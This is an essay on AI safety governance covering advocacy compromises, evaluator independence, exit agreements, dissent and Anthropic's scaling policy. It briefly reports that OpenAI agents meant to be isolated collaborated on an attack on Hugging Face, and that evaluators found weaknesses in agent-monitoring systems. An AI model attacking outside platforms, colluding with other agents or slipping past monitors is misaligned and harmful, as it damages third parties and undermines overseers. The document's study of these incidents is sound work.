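| Oppose unless amended | Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce |

A "support if amended" position suits a group with serious doubts, because the lawmakers who wrote the bill still have a reason to meet the group's terms. Those lawmakers also sponsored AB 2023 themselves, so no outside group had to defend the text as its own.

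These are the positions of organisations, and their staff may disagree. Some staff speak only for themselves, as Jessica Newman did on SB 53. Some groups explain part of their practice. METR, for instance, has published notes on how it communicates surprising findings and protects confidential information. The evidence on how leaders commit a group without consulting colleagues or allies is mostly anecdotal. One of the fuller examples is Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI.

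### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a ban, and signed SB 243. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. The group's chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to FIPA's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

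Common Sense then planned a ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a rival one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's added bans on children using certain AI systems. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would take effect. On 9 January 2026 the two sides dropped both and announced a joint measure.

Common Sense kept substantial protections in the joint measure, which required companies to check users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would also stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. The group also avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was still the campaign committee's only funder in April, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

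In exchange, the group gave up families' right to sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the attorney general would enforce the measure instead. A proposed ban on phones in schools was also dropped, according to a news report carried by MEXC. Giving up the right to sue was a large concession. SB 243, which Steyer had dismissed as worthless, already let people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 each time, so on this point the measure would have given families less than existing law.

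Steyer presented the deal as strategy. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports him saying he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children. Three months earlier he had scorned a compromise, but the veto had since shown that this governor would not sign the strict version. He may have changed tactics because his alternatives had changed, which would make the deal ordinary bargaining. OpenAI's money also made the deal more attractive, and we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

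Steyer's allies were angry at how he had handled it. John Bennett of CITED complained that Common Sense and Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying legislators alongside them. Bennett was also puzzled by the tactics, since campaigners usually open with an extremely strong proposal and bargain down. CITED and Tech Oversight, which had stood with Common Sense on AB 1064, circulated a letter of protest to legislators. According to the letter, published by Common Cause (2026), the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in force. LAist reported that the critics also objected to the measure's definition of harms to children as "severe harms", which they considered too narrow. Common Sense did not directly answer the letter, but replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country.

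Bennett's most serious objection was that once voters had passed the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it. That would have made it hard to strengthen later, so the deal was risky even for someone who accepts the general case for compromise.

The two sponsors soon paused the measure. On 12 February Encode AI and the children's group Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure and promised to oppose any bill that copied it. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules," they said in a statement published by Fairplay (2026). But the campaign committee remained open, and in March a coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely.

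Legislators then used the measure's framework in two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. Encode supported AB 2023 in April, two months after promising to fight imitations of the measure. Children Now pointed out that the bill still counted psychological harm only if it was severe. But the bill let families sue, legislators had written it, and a later legislature could change it by an ordinary vote. Encode had backed SB 53, so it doesn't reject every rule that companies accept. Its objection to the measure seems to have been largely about who wrote it and whether anyone could improve it.

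Common Sense Media joined the others and, in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children*, thanked a coalition that had built the protections "in the open". Common Sense had not worked out its own deal openly. Newsom signed SB 1119 in September with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law requires yearly risk assessments and independent child-safety audits, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

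Steyer can argue that the deal gave legislators a framework and got OpenAI to publicly accept audits, after its lobbyists had fought AB 1064. His critics can argue that their refusal turned a measure that would have been very hard to amend into an ordinary bill. Both arguments are plausible, and the result may have required both the deal and the refusal. The quarrel also shows that pressure can come from allies who oppose a compromise, as well as from companies and funders who want it endorsed.

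### Why an evaluator might be mild

Common Sense could criticise OpenAI's products without asking OpenAI for anything. An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model can't. METR has acknowledged that no law obliges companies to give outsiders this access, according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The worry about such evaluators goes as follows:

1. The developer decides whether to let an evaluator in, and on what terms.
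2. The evaluator studies what the developer agreed to show, and publishes what the terms allow.
3. If the findings are harsh, the developer can refuse next time or invite someone gentler.
4. The evaluator knows this while writing, and so has a reason to soften the report.

An organisation that refuses company money, as METR does, still has this incentive. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could survive losing any one developer's goodwill, but if several denied it access, it could no longer do much of the work its donors are paying for.

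In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate, on its premises, an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reflected badly on OpenAI because it found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked together on the attack. METR would not have published it if access had required silence about serious failures.

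METR did acknowledge a subtler effect in a footnote. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it had been aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This is direct evidence of an influence that organisations seldom admit. The usual charge of self-interest doesn't fully fit, because METR was partly trying to protect future investigations, including any by other researchers, and these benefit the public too.

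The terms of the investigation gave OpenAI several kinds of influence:

- It set the dates that the investigators could examine. The later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope, as were its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems.
- It could remove any information that was not already public. METR was allowed to state at the top of the report whether it thought anything important was missing, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important beyond what the text pointed out.
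- It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred.
- It commented on drafts, and METR made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" as well as corrections.

METR also accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth about $400,000.

Limits on scope probably matter more than edits to tone, because readers can discount polite wording but can't easily notice a question the investigators weren't allowed to ask. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to offer the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, or else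 for legislators to compel it after severe incidents.

OpenAI also behaved better than the simple account of the incentive would predict. It had planned for METR's team to spend two days on its premises. When METR complained privately in drafts that the data were unclear and incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and supplied fuller records. METR had also won better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When it released the report, METR said the companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control.

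In October METR published another critical assessment of OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. They tested the system as it stood in July, so OpenAI had probably granted the access before it knew what the August report would contain. The access therefore doesn't show that OpenAI forgave METR for that report.

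At least one developer has continued to give an evaluator access after unwelcome findings. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed parts of the company's risk reports in May, October and November and tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release.

But a company can fix a weakness in its monitoring, and it may be glad that an evaluator found it before someone else did. Following advice not to release a finished model would cost the company far more. A developer's tolerance of criticism of its monitoring is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat advice not to release a model.

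METR has also voiced criticism outside its reports on individual companies. In September its president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and on risky patterns across the industry. Before its own investigation began, METR had urged that independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An organisation that cared only about keeping developers happy would have little reason to ask for that. METR's record is strong evidence against the idea that access keeps organisations silent, but its own footnote supports the weaker claim that access affects how a report is written.

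### What financial auditors add to the comparison

Financial auditors have long had a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose accounts they check usually choose and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that studies of financial auditing find that these incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books and, they say, ignored signs of fraud. Enron is one extreme case, so it doesn't show how large the bias usually is.

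Their list of conflicts is useful for AI because several don't involve bribery or a fee. An evaluator may depend on repeat work from one developer. Its staff may have come from that developer and still hold shares they can't yet sell. They may also hope to work there later. METR's refusal of payment addresses the most obvious conflict, but not necessarily the others.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than auditors in two respects. The law requires publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor must find another and may have to explain the dismissal. A frontier developer that falls out with an evaluator can often do without one. The developer also controls what the evaluator sees, whereas an auditor can refuse to approve the accounts if the client withholds records.

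Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. They also suggest rotating assessors who work with a single company, and giving assessors a protected way to report interference. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies and might benefit from such a fund. Under the proposal, an assessor's next fee would no longer depend on writing a mild report, but assessors would still need sufficient access to the companies, as Koivula and Tlaie recognise. The fund can't guarantee that access unless developers agree in advance to admit whomever it picks, or a law requires them to.

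### Thomas Metzinger and the missing red lines

People who join an expert panel lend their names to a text before they know what it will say. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, did this when he joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group had 52 members and spent nine months writing ethics guidelines, which the Commission published in April 2019. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations. Only four of the 52 were experts in ethics. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, journalists later asked for the members' declarations of independence, and the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data.

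The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines". The final text had no red lines or "non-negotiable" principles, and referred instead to "tensions" that developers should weigh and document.

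This account comes from the losing side. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC on the panel, said that the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had made sure the term disappeared. The lobbyist declined to comment. Some written support comes from Metzinger (2019), who told an audience at the European Parliament a month before publication that no non-negotiable red lines were left. Bergmann's part shows that the people from industry did not all want the same thing.

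The panel cut its section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control, for a different reason. Metzinger thought these risks very unlikely but worth mentioning. Two academics on the panel, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed. The panel replaced it with a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many thought them unrealistic. The threat worked because the Commission needed respected names on the guidelines. So a threat to withhold an endorsement can weaken a safety standard as well as strengthen one, and it can come from people outside industry.

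Metzinger stayed on the panel but criticised its guidelines as soon as they appeared. In an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing". Times Higher Education quotes him describing this as cultivating debates about ethics to delay regulation. The guidelines were voluntary, and Metzinger wanted binding, enforceable rules. The mathematician Häggström (2019), who had helped him draft passages that the panel did not use, shared his disappointment.

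Metzinger gained some influence over a text he thought better than anything China or the United States had, and first-hand knowledge of the drafting that outside critics lacked. He gave up the red lines, and his name still appeared on the guidelines. But by criticising them publicly, he reduced the risk that readers would take his membership for approval. Speaking out doesn't seem to have ended his involvement. The following year he and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote that "Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics", as Peschl recounts. A tenured philosopher needs less from AI companies than an evaluator or a small advocacy group does, so others may find it harder to follow his example.

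The EU's AI Act, adopted five years later, restored some of the lost red lines by banning social scoring and restricting the police's use of live facial recognition. This suggests that weak guidelines don't permanently satisfy the demand for rules, but the five-year delay is consistent with Metzinger's accusation that industry was buying time.

### Chairing the EU's code of practice

Independent experts had more responsibility when the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, because they chaired the process. Civil society groups and companies both complained about it. A text can attract complaints from both sides wherever it falls between their demands, so the complaints don't show that it is balanced, though officials often treat them that way. The code's requirements are a better basis for judging it. Unlike the guidelines of 2019, it is tied to legal duties,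 and Koivula and Tlaie note that it sets out when a developer must have an independent assessment. That gives evaluators a firmer basis for access than a developer's goodwill.

Chairs have more control over a text than ordinary members, but they are less free to disown it. Metzinger was one of 52 members and could plausibly blame the others. A chair who has decided which objections to accept can't easily do that, and readers will give the chair's name more weight because of that control. A panel could make it easier for chairs to distance themselves from a text by publishing their reservations, and those of members, alongside it. The 2019 group did this once, in its footnote on long-term risks.

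## What dissent costs, and how much goes unspoken

People who have worked for an AI company often have more to lose by speaking out than a tenured philosopher like Metzinger does. Until 2024, many had also signed away the right to criticise their former employer.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Non-disparagement clauses, in which departing staff promise to say nothing negative about the company, have been standard for years, as Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*. OpenAI's version was much harsher than usual. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), it lasted for life, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Those shares could be worth millions of dollars. People who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders couldn't tell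 whether a former employee stayed quiet out of contentment or because of the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that he gave up equity making up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an exit agreement. A month later the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreement's terms in a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then published documents signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over employees' shares.

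OpenAI backed down within a week. It told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, which seems to cover Kokotajlo's, and it removed the clause from its exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released people from the promise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed over 500 former employees who might have signed, some of whom by then worked for evaluators or government AI safety institutes. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. One former employee said in the comments that the release had left the secrecy clause in place, so he had to ask permission to mention it.

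Anthropic used secret clauses too. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* discloses that Nanda, a researcher who left in 2022 after six months, accepted one in return for cash. He had no Anthropic equity at risk, and the company paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. It released him from the clause when he asked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity and had started removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June 2024. He said that anyone who had signed could now say so, though the company would still honour mutual agreements. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but a critic replied that those he had seen clearly forbade it.

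Removing these clauses probably changed less than one might expect. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, had signed OpenAI's agreement when she left the company. She assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. But she wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She blamed ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything an employee learned on the job, and the companies' informal power. A company can be a bit less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. Barnes also mentioned that researchers want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners, a motive that doesn't come from company pressure.

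### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and served him a subpoena for documents from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which then had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was challenging its plan to become a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

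Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, had a similar visit in Oklahoma. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but that the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He later told an interviewer quoted by Landymore that it was "a bit scary" to know that such a valuable company had his address.

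OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as routine. He said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, who owned a competitor, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether rivals were behind its critics. A lawyer for the company described the effort as exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon added that lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down, that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

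This explains some of what OpenAI asked for. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reprints all nine requests in Encode's subpoena, and most concern Musk, his associates or his bid for the company. But one asks for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they involve Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the subpoenaed groups, pointed out that Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. The Midas Project and two other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in the case. All these groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

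The journalist Timothy Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Kwon's defence of the requests counts somewhat against this, since a company embarrassed by its lawyers could have apologised, as OpenAI did over the exit agreements. Whatever the motive, the targets needed lawyers, and people who had spoken to them in confidence had reason to worry, a result Page called a tax on criticism of OpenAI.

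Encode refused to hand over any documents and SB 53 became law, but Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period" of his professional life. He kept the request about SB 53 to himself until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want the coverage to focus on a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Some silence is therefore tactical and ends once a vote is over. SB 53 was a compromise standard, so accepting a modest rule evidently doesn't protect a group if a company wants a weaker one.

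TechCrunch reported that October that many nonprofit leaders it contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that the subpoenas didn't seem great. Even a large company can be attacked for supporting regulation. The same month, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). But Anthropic could afford lawyers, and Hoffman, a billionaire, defended it publicly.

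### Resigning, and what whistleblower laws protect

An employee who can't change a policy can resign, but outsiders often learn less from resignations than they hope. William Saunders, who quit OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI's safety staff, and said the pace of development terrified him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. But he cited several crises besides AI and named no rule the company had broken, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular standard.

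One long-serving Anthropic employee tried to guard against such pressure by writing down in advance what would justify quitting. The list included a severe or wilful breach of the company's scaling policy, or misleading the public about it. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. The employee believed that none of the conditions for quitting had been met, and disagreed strongly with Anthropic's critics. A reader asked how the February 2026 rewrite of the policy could not count as a breach. The person who writes such a list also decides how to interpret it, but having one probably makes them less likely to drift into approval without noticing.

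In June 2024 current and former OpenAI staff, with Kokotajlo among the organisers, published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific allegations thin, and noted that, according to the letter, confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more.

California has since given some of these people legal protection. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish or gag staff who report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53 itself. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who could fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.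 They exclude contractors, as well as engineers elsewhere in the company who come across a danger, although general Californian law protects employees who report lawbreaking. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is wider and includes contractors and former staff.

Neither regime does much for someone who thinks a standard is too weak. Whistleblower laws protect people who report dangers or violations, usually to an authority. A researcher who says on a podcast that the company's safety framework is inadequate is giving an opinion about a lawful policy. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic similarly allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches, but not to make a disparaging remark in public. No whistleblower law helps Encode or The Midas Project, whose staff don't work for the companies they criticise.

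### How a whole field can stay quiet

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure. The term is broader than self-censorship. A researcher who thinks a bill is too weak but keeps quiet for fear of the consequences is censoring herself. If she praises it as a strong framework, she is falsifying her preference. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran described people as weighing the satisfaction of speaking their minds against the damage to their reputation. The damage is usually smaller when many others have already said the same thing, so each person's choice depends on everyone else's.

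The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how unstable this can be. He described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. His example was a riot, but the idea applies just as well to criticism of a bill.

Suppose ten safety researchers all think a bill is too weak. The first to speak out would lose 10 units of reputation, and each colleague who has already spoken reduces that loss by 1. The researchers differ only in how much reputation they would give up to speak their minds. The boldest would give up 10 units, the next 9, and so on down to 1. The boldest speaks at once. The second would then lose only 9 units, so they speak too, and then the third does. The number of colleagues each researcher needs to hear from first runs from 0 for the boldest to 9 for the most cautious, so all ten end up speaking.

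If the second researcher values speaking out at 8 instead of 9, that person's threshold rises from 1 to 2. The boldest researcher still speaks, but nobody follows, because each of the others is waiting for at least two people to speak first. All ten still think the bill is too weak, and the average value they place on speaking out has fallen only from 5.5 to 5.4. Yet a legislator who would have heard ten critics hears one, and may conclude that the other nine are satisfied.

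If just one outsider whom the researchers respect also criticised the bill, the two people waiting for two others to speak would join in, and the rest would follow. An organiser could get the same result by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once enough people had signed. Waiting for others to speak first can also hide support for compromise. On a forum where most people distrust AI companies, a researcher who thinks a modest bill is good enough might keep that quiet.

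### What researchers think in private

If nine out of ten researchers say nothing publicly about a bill, they may be hiding objections or they may have none. The same uncertainty affects the dispute over stopping AI development. People who don't call for a halt may secretly want one, as Leahy and Alfour alleged, or they may not want one.

First-hand accounts leave little doubt that some people hold back. In a 2025 exchange with Soares, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that staff at large companies need permission to give interviews, and that press departments often require the right to edit podcasts. Someone who used an appearance to say that the world should stop would probably not get permission again, according to the researcher, who also admitted that listeners who took a recent podcast interview as fully frank might draw wrong conclusions. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind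 described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when leaving OpenAI would hardly have mattered to him.

The DeepMind researcher hid some of his views, but he also sincerely disagreed with the people who wanted him to demand a halt. He doubted that a global ban was the best practical policy, and would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of people at AI companies publicly called for a stop. He regarded the media rules as normal corporate caution and thought arguing inside the company did more good.

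Dependence on a company doesn't always keep people quiet either. METR needs access from developers, yet Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that any "reasonable" civilisation would be taking AI much more slowly. She also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that getting AI's benefits sooner would not be worth a 1% risk of destroying civilisation.

Public statements suggest that people distinguish between admitting the danger and calling for a halt. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator raised Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. A commenter under Leahy and Alfour's essay considered his answer a lie of omission. Two weeks later, though, Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction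 from AI should be a global priority.

None of the three company heads who had signed the earlier statement about extinction signed the October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most respected researchers in the field. The simplest explanation for the company heads' absence is that they wanted to keep building. It can't have been fear of seeming alarmist, since they had already signed a statement about extinction. We can infer much less from a junior safety researcher's missing name, because the researcher may have disagreed, feared an employer's reaction, or never seen the statement.

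Surveys offer respondents some protection from these pressures. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. This is evidence against a hidden majority of AI researchers favouring a slowdown. It is weaker evidence about safety researchers, who were a small part of the sample and are presumably more worried. Choosing "somewhat slower" is also much weaker than supporting a halt.

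The end of the secret exit agreements did not release a large amount of withheld criticism. Once Anthropic had released him, Nanda wrote that he didn't have "anything too disparaging to say". He worried that the company was pushing AI capabilities forward without explaining itself clearly, but he was broadly a fan and would have considered going back. A former OpenAI employee whom the company had released thought most people weren't inclined to criticise an old employer anyway. This supports the view that many quiet people have no great objection to voice, but it is only a rough test, because the released staff still had confidentiality agreements to keep and friends at the companies.

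### Telling hidden dissent from disagreement

An anonymous survey could separate the two explanations if its questions covered the size of the danger, support for a pause, and what respondents have already said in public. The questions about a pause would have to specify who stops and who enforces it, because someone can favour a global pause and, like Christiano, doubt the value of a Western one.

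| Question | If many are hiding a wish for a halt | If most do not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Would you favour a halt that all major countries enforced? | Many say yes | Few say yes |
| Have you said so publicly or to a legislator? | Many of those in favour have not | Most of those in favour have |
| Would you sign a call for a halt if 50 colleagues had signed? | Support rises sharply | Support barely changes |
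| How many of your colleagues favour a halt? | Guesses are well below the true share | Guesses are roughly right |

The question about 50 colleagues estimates Granovetter's thresholds, but people might also follow colleagues because they trust their judgment. Asking whether respondents would sign if their employer promised not to mind would help separate fear from deference. Researchers could use the same survey to ask everyone who endorsed SB 53 whether they thought it adequate, and whether they had shared that view with the people who quoted them.

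The field is so small that a survey response giving someone's employer and speciality may identify them. A list experiment avoids this. Researchers give half the respondents four unrelated statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus "I would support an enforced global halt". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% support a halt, though no one has revealed their own answer. If only 15% say yes when asked directly, about another 25% support a halt but don't say so. If both methods give 15%, researchers' silence mostly reflects their actual views.

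That secrecy makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so even a gap of 25 points would be only just detectable. A survey would need a large share of the field to take part, including people who suspect their employer would rather they didn't.

Companies could also collect dissent themselves. Barnes liked Christiano's idea that a company could mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which it would have to display alongside them. She thought this would suit a promise to pause development at a given capability level. Readers of a safety framework could then see whether the people expected to carry it out believed in it, as long as the company couldn't work out who had written what.

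## Did voluntary safety frameworks hold?

Many safety researchers wanted the company policies of 2023 to include a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle. Anthropic's policy is the best place to check whether developers kept such promises, because it came first and the company has published every version.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. In early 2025 all its models had second-level protections. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from that March, the company explained when a model would need the third level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rule worked like this:

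1. The threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining such a weapon and using it.
2. Anthropic tests for this ability in full when a model is well ahead of the last one it fully tested, or when six months of improvements have accumulated. If it can't show that the model is clearly below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.
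3. A model over the threshold needs safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights.
4. If those protections aren't ready, Anthropic must promptly bring the risk down to an acceptable level until they are. If it can't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, it must pause development and deployment, as GovAI explained in its analysis of the old policy.

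Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025, when it switched on the third-level protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had the safeguards ready, so its promise to pause did not apply. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky wrote that nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had found a wide grey zone between safe and dangerous models, where the designers had imagined a clear line. In that zone it could justify precautions but could not have convinced anyone else that there was an emergency.

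### The outsiders who designed it

Some of the best-known people who vouched for the framework had helped to write it. The idea came from outside Anthropic, which credited it to Christiano and METR in the first version of its policy and thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration" (Anthropic, 2023). Karnofsky helped METR to develop and pitch the framework. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's board now consults that trust before it changes the policy.

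Karnofsky now says the policies were meant to prepare the way for regulation, make companies work hard on safeguards they had publicly said they needed, and bring people closer to agreeing on which capabilities were dangerous. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, which is consistent with what he wrote in 2023. But METR had said that adopting such a policy should be a reliable signal that a developer would notice when scaling became too dangerous and would react. The public was therefore entitled to think that companies were prepared to pause, even if nobody was aiming for a pause.

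METR had also recognised that careful companies might stop while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a policy could let a developer carry on in that case if the developer told its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### From Seoul to the rewrite

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies that had never written a scaling policy made a similar promise. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise one that ignored them. Anthropic said in 2025 that its policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but it did not mention them in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy.

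Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times before that rewrite. In October 2024 it began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, and stopped specifying the tests in advance. It also reviewed its own compliance and admitted some small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Reporting such a short delay shows that the company was taking at least the details of its policy seriously.

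The March 2025 change mattered more. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for the fourth level before it trained a model that needed the third. The section for those tests was empty, which had worried Habryka. Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and two months later it switched on the third-level protections. Greenblatt's forecast hadn't covered this situation, but the promise was meant for it.

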